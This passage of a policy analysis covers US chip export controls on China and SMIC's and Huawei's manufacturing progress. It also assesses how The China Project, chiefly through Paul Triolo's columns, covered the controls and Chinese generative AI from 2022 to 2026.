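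Much of the expansion concerned AI chips. To stay within the October 2022 controls, Nvidia had made versions of its best GPUs for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the 600 threshold. According to Patel and colleagues, these chips were almost as useful for AI as the originals. The expansion dropped the data-exchange condition and set new limits on computing power. It also created what Goujon called a "gray zone" of chips just below those limits, which companies could sell only after notifying the US government. She read this as a message to Nvidia, AMD and Intel to stop designing chips around the rules for Chinese customers.

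The Commerce Department also put Biren and Moore Threads, two leading Chinese GPU designers, on the Entity List. Goujon said that Washington was asking American companies to give up sales, and that it could claim to be "leveling the playing field" by restricting their strongest Chinese competitors, which could expect large state subsidies. She was describing how officials might win the industry's support, so her comment is weak evidence of why they chose those two companies.

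The outlet's introduction to the interview said the rules on chipmaking machines aligned Washington with the Netherlands and Japan. Goujon thought they went further, since they appeared to include older DUV machines from ASML that the Dutch rules did not cover. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis had complained that China could still import and service the same series of machines that TSMC had used for 7 nm. Countries with equivalent controls would get easier licensing, which gave the Dutch government a reason to tighten its own rules. The expansion also required licences for chipmaking equipment going to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

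Jaramillo also asked whether the rules would stop SMIC more effectively. Goujon expected SMIC to reach more advanced nodes "with time", and doubted that American officials believed otherwise. She suggested that they might consider the controls "good enough" if they slowed China significantly and made its production less efficient. This aim is more realistic than stopping SMIC at 14 nm, but it is also easy to meet, because almost any restriction makes production less efficient. A stricter test is whether SMIC falls further behind TSMC, or at least stops catching up.

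### RISC-V as a way round

Jaramillo's other report that month, The China Project's *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech*, dealt with instruction set architectures, a part of chip design that the rules had barely touched. An instruction set architecture is the list of basic commands a processor understands, and software has to match it. Intel's x86 dominates computers and data centres, while most phones use designs licensed from the British company Arm. RISC-V, an alternative that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created in 2010, is free for anyone to use.

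Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, wanted to require Americans to get a licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese companies. Kevin Krewell, an analyst of processor designs, answered that the instruction set was already public and that no government could take it back. The organisation that maintains it had moved to Switzerland because members feared American restrictions, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent had seats on its board. The US government could, however, stop an American company such as SiFive from licensing its own high-performance RISC-V designs to Chinese customers. SiFive would then lose business, and Intel and Arm might gain some.

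The report explains the legal and technical difficulty well, but nearly everyone Jaramillo interviewed opposed restrictions, including a SiFive executive with sales at stake. It also says little about how much RISC-V would help China. A free instruction set removes the risk of losing Arm's licences, but a company still has to design a fast processor and find a factory to make it. Huawei did not need RISC-V for the Mate 60 Pro, whose processor used Arm's instruction set.

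Baptista (2024) reported in *China bets on open-source chips as US export controls mount* that a Chinese military academy had patented a RISC-V chip. The Commerce Department told Congress in spring 2024 that it was reviewing the security risks, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *America's Commerce Department is Reviewing China's Use of RISC-V Chips*. Washington's later chip rules have concentrated on finished chips, factories and data centres.

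### SMIC and Huawei since 2023

SMIC's manufacturing has continued to improve slowly. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's newest process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, and described it as an improved version of 7 nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly higher than that of TSMC's N6 process. In 2023 SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC would make a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, so N+3 arrived on time but was less dense than forecast.

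TSMC began making N6 chips in volume in 2020, so SMIC matched N6's density about five years later. The Kirin 9000s of 2023 was also about five years behind TSMC's first 7 nm process, and SMIC's first 7 nm chips, in 2022, were four years behind it. The controls have therefore not pushed SMIC backwards, which Allen thought was Washington's aim, but SMIC has not caught up either. It might have closed the gap if it had had EUV machines, which is the best argument that the rules passed Goujon's test.

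Density also makes SMIC's process look better than it is. The small, power-saving cores in Apple's processors do 20% more work on integer calculations than the Kirin 9030's fastest core, while using 1 watt to its 4.5. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's designs and part from SMIC's process. Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, reported for the state-run *Global Times* that Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026. The chip stacks layers of logic and, by the company's account, improves the phone's performance by 42%. Stacking puts more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Triolo's "stopgap" has supported at least three years of phones, longer than the word suggests, though he was right that Huawei would struggle to keep up with the leaders.

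Some foreign dependencies have weakened. Ahmad and Wagner found recent Chinese memory from CXMT in some Mate 80 phones and Samsung memory in others. The Samsung chips were a current type, so Huawei was no longer relying on its old stock. Huawei had also designed several processors while cut off from American design software, a restriction Allen had listed in 2022 as one of the barriers facing Chinese chip designers.

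AI chips are harder to make than phone processors, largely because they are bigger. At a defect density of 0.14, the formula that gives a yield of 82% for a phone processor gives only 33% for a data-centre chip of eight square centimetres. That density was for an older and simpler process than N+3, so N+3's yields could well be worse. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 was good enough for phones but would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields would be too low. That leaves SMIC's older 7 nm process, which SemiAnalysis had expected Chinese companies to use to make large numbers of AI chips by 2025. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC, on the government's orders, is licensing both processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong. If Hua Hong masters them, sanctions on SMIC alone will have less effect.

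### China's lithography machines

Triolo's forecast that a Chinese EUV machine was "some years off" has held so far. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to a summary in Asia Times, it generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, and people involved thought 2030 was a more realistic date for doing so than the official target of 2028.

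In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source that it claimed had 90% Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production. Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, noted that state-funded projects are under pressure to announce results. Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors and positioning.

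Progress on DUV is more immediate. A state-backed company in Shanghai has started producing water-film DUV machines, with the first due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The title is a mocking reference to a June forecast, but that forecast was about commercial-scale production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures, five machines as fast as ASML's could process about 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, a third of the output expected from SMIC's first 7 nm factory. Production at that rate would help SMIC if it lost access to Dutch machines, but could not soon replace them.

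### American chip rules since 2023

Washington has tightened some rules since the October 2023 expansion and loosened others. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American controls over goods made abroad. A month later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

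Trade bargaining then began to affect the controls. Ahmad and Wagner recount that in 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction within two months as part of a deal over rare earths. That September the bureau extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, which would have partly addressed Xiaomeng Lu's objection about companies hiding behind others. According to the Federal Register (2025), it then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

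The clearest loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain AI chips to China. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker sells for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026), and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Triolo had asked in 2022 whether Washington would ever release older chips as technology advanced, and it has now begun to do so under these conditions.

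Access through other countries has become harder. Since November 2023 American exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, a requirement the bureau restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent computing power from a foreign-owned data centre. Goujon noted in 2023 that the bureau had asked for comments on such rentals in the October expansion, and called the request the "seedling" of a future rule.

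That rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the leading AI chip of 2023, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide this computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged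 that those five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on.

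## Generative AI, the race narrative and the outlet's editorial line

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, became the most visible use of the chips Washington had just restricted. Chinese companies hurried to build their own versions. The China Project's account of that effort came almost entirely from Triolo, who wrote articles about it in April and September 2023 and discussed it with Kuo on the Sinica Podcast in August.

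### Censors, regulators and chips

In The China Project's April article *ChatGPT and China*, Triolo named three problems for Chinese developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots: choosing training data, obtaining advanced chips and avoiding trouble with regulators. He expected censorship to matter most at first and hardware later.

That week the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published draft rules requiring generated content to embody "core socialist values". Developers first train a language model on as much text as they can collect. They then adjust its behaviour using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Western companies use this second stage to discourage abuse and bias, and a Chinese company could also use it to stop a model from discussing Xi Jinping. Triolo called this "political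 alignment". He thought training only on censored text would be riskier, because users would raise forbidden subjects anyway and a model that had not been trained on them might respond unpredictably. Either way, engineers who worked on political alignment had less time to improve the model.

By August the regulator had relaxed its rules. In The China Project's *The state of China’s generative AI*, Kuo and Triolo explained that the July version no longer made companies guarantee the truth of their training data and output. The regulator had also dropped a deadline of two or three months for retraining a model that produced forbidden content, and limited the rules to services open to the public. Triolo had just met the leading developers in China. He said they worried less about their own regulator than about American chip controls, partly because they planned to sell mainly to other businesses.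 Huawei, for example, was offering its Pangu models to coal mines and weather forecasters.

He described several ways around the chip shortage. Companies were stockpiling the A800 and H800, GPUs that Nvidia made for China with slower chip-to-chip links, and were probably buying restricted chips through front companies. Huawei and Baidu had their own processors. Alibaba and Baidu also offered customers Llama, which the American company Meta had trained on its own chips and released for others to use.

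Triolo gave figures for the stockpile in September 2023, in The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered 100,000 A800s for about $1 billion. That was ten times the number of faster A100s that, he had written in April, OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. This helps explain why he judged the effect of the controls "minimal in the short to medium term" and thought further controls would be "important but not decisive". He expected the worst hardware trouble in two or three years. Some of it came sooner, because the October 2023 expansion of the controls required licences for both the A800 and the H800 while part of the industry's orders, worth about $5 billion in total, was still due for delivery in 2024.

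### How far behind

Triolo never said how many months or years behind the Chinese companies were. Kuo said that reviewers had found the first Chinese models "not quite ready for primetime". But in September Triolo reported that some estimates had Baidu's Ernie Bot beating OpenAI's GPT-4 on several measures, and that Tencent claimed its Hunyuan model made things up 30% less often than Llama 2. He warned that both claims were hard to verify. He gave no such warning when he reported that Wen Hui, a model from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had outperformed GPT-3.5. That claim looks mistaken, since Wen Hui appeared in 2021 and GPT-3.5 in 2022.

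He based the September article mainly on conversations with the Chinese developers, and he had told Kuo that his summer trip was "largely client-focused". These contacts were good sources on chip orders and dealings with the regulator, but less reliable on whether Chinese AI was falling behind, because a company trying to win customers has little reason to admit it.

### How the controls might help

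At the end of the April article, Triolo wrote that by restricting hardware, the United States "may have ensured that Chinese companies will dominate the generative AI space", both in China and in developing countries that favoured Beijing's approach. He argued that the shortage would push engineers to get more out of weaker chips through better software and unusual combinations of hardware. It would also give nearly a dozen Chinese GPU designers a reason to move faster, although they still had to pay for new designs and find a substitute for CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers use. China had plenty of programmers and rich companies to do this work. He also expected the two countries' rules and technology to diverge, leaving Chinese companies with markets of their own.

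The argument resembles the one about "long-term gain" for Chinese chipmakers and has a similar gap. It gives good reasons to expect Chinese companies to become more self-reliant, but not to expect them to become better than they would have been with Nvidia's best chips. Their dominance at home hardly depended on the controls, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and the censorship rules would have kept out most foreign chatbots anyway. Triolo also wrote in the same article that the hardware disadvantage would grow. Both forecasts can be true only if ingenuity more than makes up for the weaker chips, and he gave no reason to expect that.

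### The August 2023 investment order

On 9 August 2023, the day Kuo and Triolo recorded their podcast, Biden ordered restrictions on new American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, AI and quantum computing. Jaramillo reported it in The China Project's *Biden to bar new U.S. money going to some China tech firms* (2023). The administration worried most about the help venture capitalists give small companies besides money, such as management advice and introductions to talent. It was less concerned about index funds that buy shares in large listed companies, and it did not propose to restrict existing investments.

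Republicans in Congress thought the order was too soft. McCaul objected that it spared existing investments and left out biotechnology and energy. Gallagher said its loopholes were "wide enough to sail the PLA Navy fleet through". His committee had found that index funds from BlackRock and MSCI legally included at least 49 Chinese companies on US government blacklists. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, called the order essential but said it could not be "the final step".

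The analysts Jaramillo interviewed doubted that the order would achieve much. Taylor Loeb of the consultancy Trivium China pointed out that most of the money in Chinese technology was Chinese. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that only two of the 38 OECD countries, South Korea and Japan, had anything comparable, and theirs was narrower. Triolo reported a month later that Chinese AI developers were not very worried about the order.

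Loeb also expected the restrictions to grow. When the Treasury published its final rules, the Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, welcomed them but found "significant flaws and omissions" and called on Congress to go further. Congress did so in December 2025, writing limits on outbound investment into law and adding hypersonic systems to the technologies covered.

### Race and Cold War

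The outlet's writers used the language of conflict most freely when writing about chips. In his first October 2022 column for The China Project, Triolo treated the "U.S.-China Technology Cold War" as an established fact. Yeh wrote in her report for the outlet that the controls had escalated "the tech rivalry between the two superpowers". She also quoted Triolo, who said Washington had "essentially declared war" on China's ability to advance its use of high-performance computing, and Jim Lewis, who compared the policy to the rules at the height of the Cold War.

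Triolo was more careful about generative AI. He began his April article by asking readers to look at it first "outside the usual lens of great power competition", and complained that hype about ChatGPT was feeding a narrative of an "AI arms race". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had just published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Many people replied that China would not pause and would therefore gain an advantage. Triolo noted that the race narrative was being used to argue against restraint at home, but did not ask who benefited from it. He also used the language of competition himself when he forecast Chinese dominance, and the article's full headline presented it as an explanation of "the generative AI race".

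On the podcast, Triolo questioned the military case for the controls. He argued that controls on nuclear technology aim at a known weapon, while nobody could name the AI application that would change the military balance. He said most uses of generative AI were civilian and he was still trying to understand why it worried Washington. Kuo suggested that it let anyone program, and Triolo agreed that it could speed up software development. That concession weakens his objection, because a model that writes code for a mining company can also write military software.

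Kuo joked that China was in its "Star Trek phase" and America in its "black mirror phase", meaning that China was hopeful about technology while America feared it. He said that national security concerns should be taken "very seriously", but he accepted Triolo's argument that separation could make Americans less safe. Triolo said that if Chinese and American researchers stopped publishing and meeting, neither country would know what the other was building, making dangerous surprises more likely. He recalled that the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had once moved it to avoid the Chinese New Year. He probably meant AAAI, which changed its dates for that reason in 2017.

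### Was there an editorial line?

An editorial on the subject by Goldkorn or Kuo would be the clearest evidence of an editorial line. None of the nine latest pieces on Goldkorn's author page at The China Project is about the technology rivalry. The closest is a news item on Beijing's draft rules for AI in medicine. But these pieces go back only to July 2023, so there may have been an editorial at the time of the October 2022 controls. Table.Media's *The atmosphere in the USA is reflexively anti-China* (2023) is an interview Goldkorn gave that December, after the outlet had closed. It gives his personal view of the public mood, not the outlet's position on chips.

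Triolo's columns do not settle the question either, because his employer called them op-eds, the usual term for opinion pieces by outside contributors. The term appears in both DGA Group's notice and Albright Stonebridge Group's *Paul Triolo for The China Project on U.S.-China tensions*.

To test for a less explicit editorial line, the table counts the sources in each of six pieces the outlet ran on AI and American restrictions. Sources are the people and publications whose views of the restrictions a piece reports, excluding authors, hosts and guests. "Supporters" includes those who wanted tougher measures.

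| Piece | Triolo's role | Supporters | Opponents | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column on the coming chip rules, October 2022 | Author | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| News report on the controls, October 2022 | Source | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Article on ChatGPT and China, April 2023 | Author | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Podcast on generative AI, August 2023 | Guest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| News report on the investment order, August 2023 | None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
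| Article on generative AI, September 2023 | Author | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two news reports are balanced, with four supporters and four opponents between them. All the supporters were American politicians or officials, and all the opponents spoke for the Chinese government or its media. Among the analysts, Lewis expected the controls to work, while Triolo, Loeb and Lovely were critical or doubtful. The commentary is much less balanced. Triolo wrote three of the six pieces, was the guest on a fourth and a source in a fifth, and nobody with his knowledge of the industry argued the opposite case at similar length.

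The six pieces were chosen for their subject, which was Triolo's speciality, so they cannot represent the outlet's whole output. None of the ten latest items on The China Project's semiconductor page is his, but one, an article by Kyriakos Petrakakos, has a similar message, that export controls might push Chinese chipmakers to innovate. According to the summary above The China Project's *U.S. policy on China tech and chips*, a 2022 podcast with Triolo, Washington's policies "might actually be undermining U.S. national security". The notes for the same episode, The China Project's *Semiconductors and the unspoken U.S. tech policy on China, with Paul Triolo*, list a segment on why the United States was "lighting a fire" under Chinese self-sufficiency. Editors, rather than contributors, usually write such summaries and notes.

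The outlet therefore seems to have had no stated position on the controls, but its commentary leaned towards the view that they would backfire. Its reliance on one well-informed columnist could explain most of this leaning, which is not evidence for the accusations about the outlet's loyalties, since many American companies and analysts held the same view.

### Chinese AI since 2023

DeepSeek, a company Triolo had not mentioned, provided the best test of his argument. An offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, it released a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024. A month later it released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model on mathematics and programming. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out at about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost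 $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek's engineers kept the cost down partly by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text. They also did much of the arithmetic at low precision and reserved part of every chip for managing data exchange, the H800's weak point. Triolo had predicted this kind of software workaround in April 2023.

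The controls probably made Chinese engineers more efficient, but DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that the controls made Chinese AI stronger. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, which are American chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. And because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could apply them on far more hardware.

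*The DeepSeek Moment*, on Kuo's Sinica Podcast site, described the "astonishment" of many Americans at this success and asked why Chinese achievements kept surprising them. Triolo had warned of surprises if researchers stopped publishing. But DeepSeek had published its V3 report weeks before the shock, so inattention explains this surprise better than secrecy does.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2026 the gap was still months, and Chinese companies made the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap in computing power was much larger. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI researchers and colleagues found that about 75% of the capacity they surveyed was in the United States and 15% in China. The survey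 covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the five-to-one ratio is approximate. It still suggests that Chinese developers got much more out of each chip, learned quickly from American work, or both.

Open-weight models also ease the shortage, because customers run them on their own hardware. In 2023 Chinese companies were building on Meta's Llama. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, chief executive of San Francisco-based Airbnb, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he found good, fast and cheap. Triolo had expected Chinese companies to win customers in developing countries instead. He had also expected them to concentrate on business applications until the regulations settled, but in January 2025 DeepSeek's general-purpose chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

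### Critics and defenders of the race narrative

Early in Biden's presidency, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, observed that technology executives were promoting the story of a "tech cold war" with China to argue against regulation. The argument is useful to them because they can say that almost any rule slows American companies down while Chinese ones carry on. Having an interest doesn't make them wrong, though, and companies on both sides of the chip debate have commercial interests. Nvidia wants to sell to China, while Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain if they are short of chips.

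Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was in line with the industry's usual rate of improvement. Companies spend such savings on better models, so demand for chips keeps rising, and he expected the most capable systems of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of them. Export controls could stop China from getting that many. A temporary American lead might then become permanent, because AI systems would help build their successors.

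If AI speeds up its own development, a seven-month lead could decide a great deal. If it spreads like most earlier technologies, a rival seven months behind will soon have nearly everything the leader has, and the costs of the controls are harder to justify. The Asia Society's introduction to a later essay by Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, presents the military argument that limiting China's access to advanced computing may be prudent, even at a "clear and mounting" economic cost, because the technology could shape future balances of power. Triolo now calls export controls an important tool, but wants clearer definitions and thresholds that keep up with the industry.

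American policy has moved between these positions. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the October 2023 expansion. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes the reversal partly to Trump's taste for deals and China's hold over critical raw materials, but also to "a clash of worldviews" about what controls are for. In December 2025 the administration agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, announcing a discussion with Triolo that month, described this as a departure from a policy meant to preserve America's lead in "the AI race". Some experts feared the sales would help Chinese companies catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used the race narrative to argue for sales, saying America would win if the world's developers, including China's, built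 on American chips.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) takes the Cold War comparison more literally by examining CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's restrictions grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The paper calls the current controls on China "similarly porous". Porous controls can still preserve a lead, however, if companies that have to smuggle chips get fewer of them and pay more for each.
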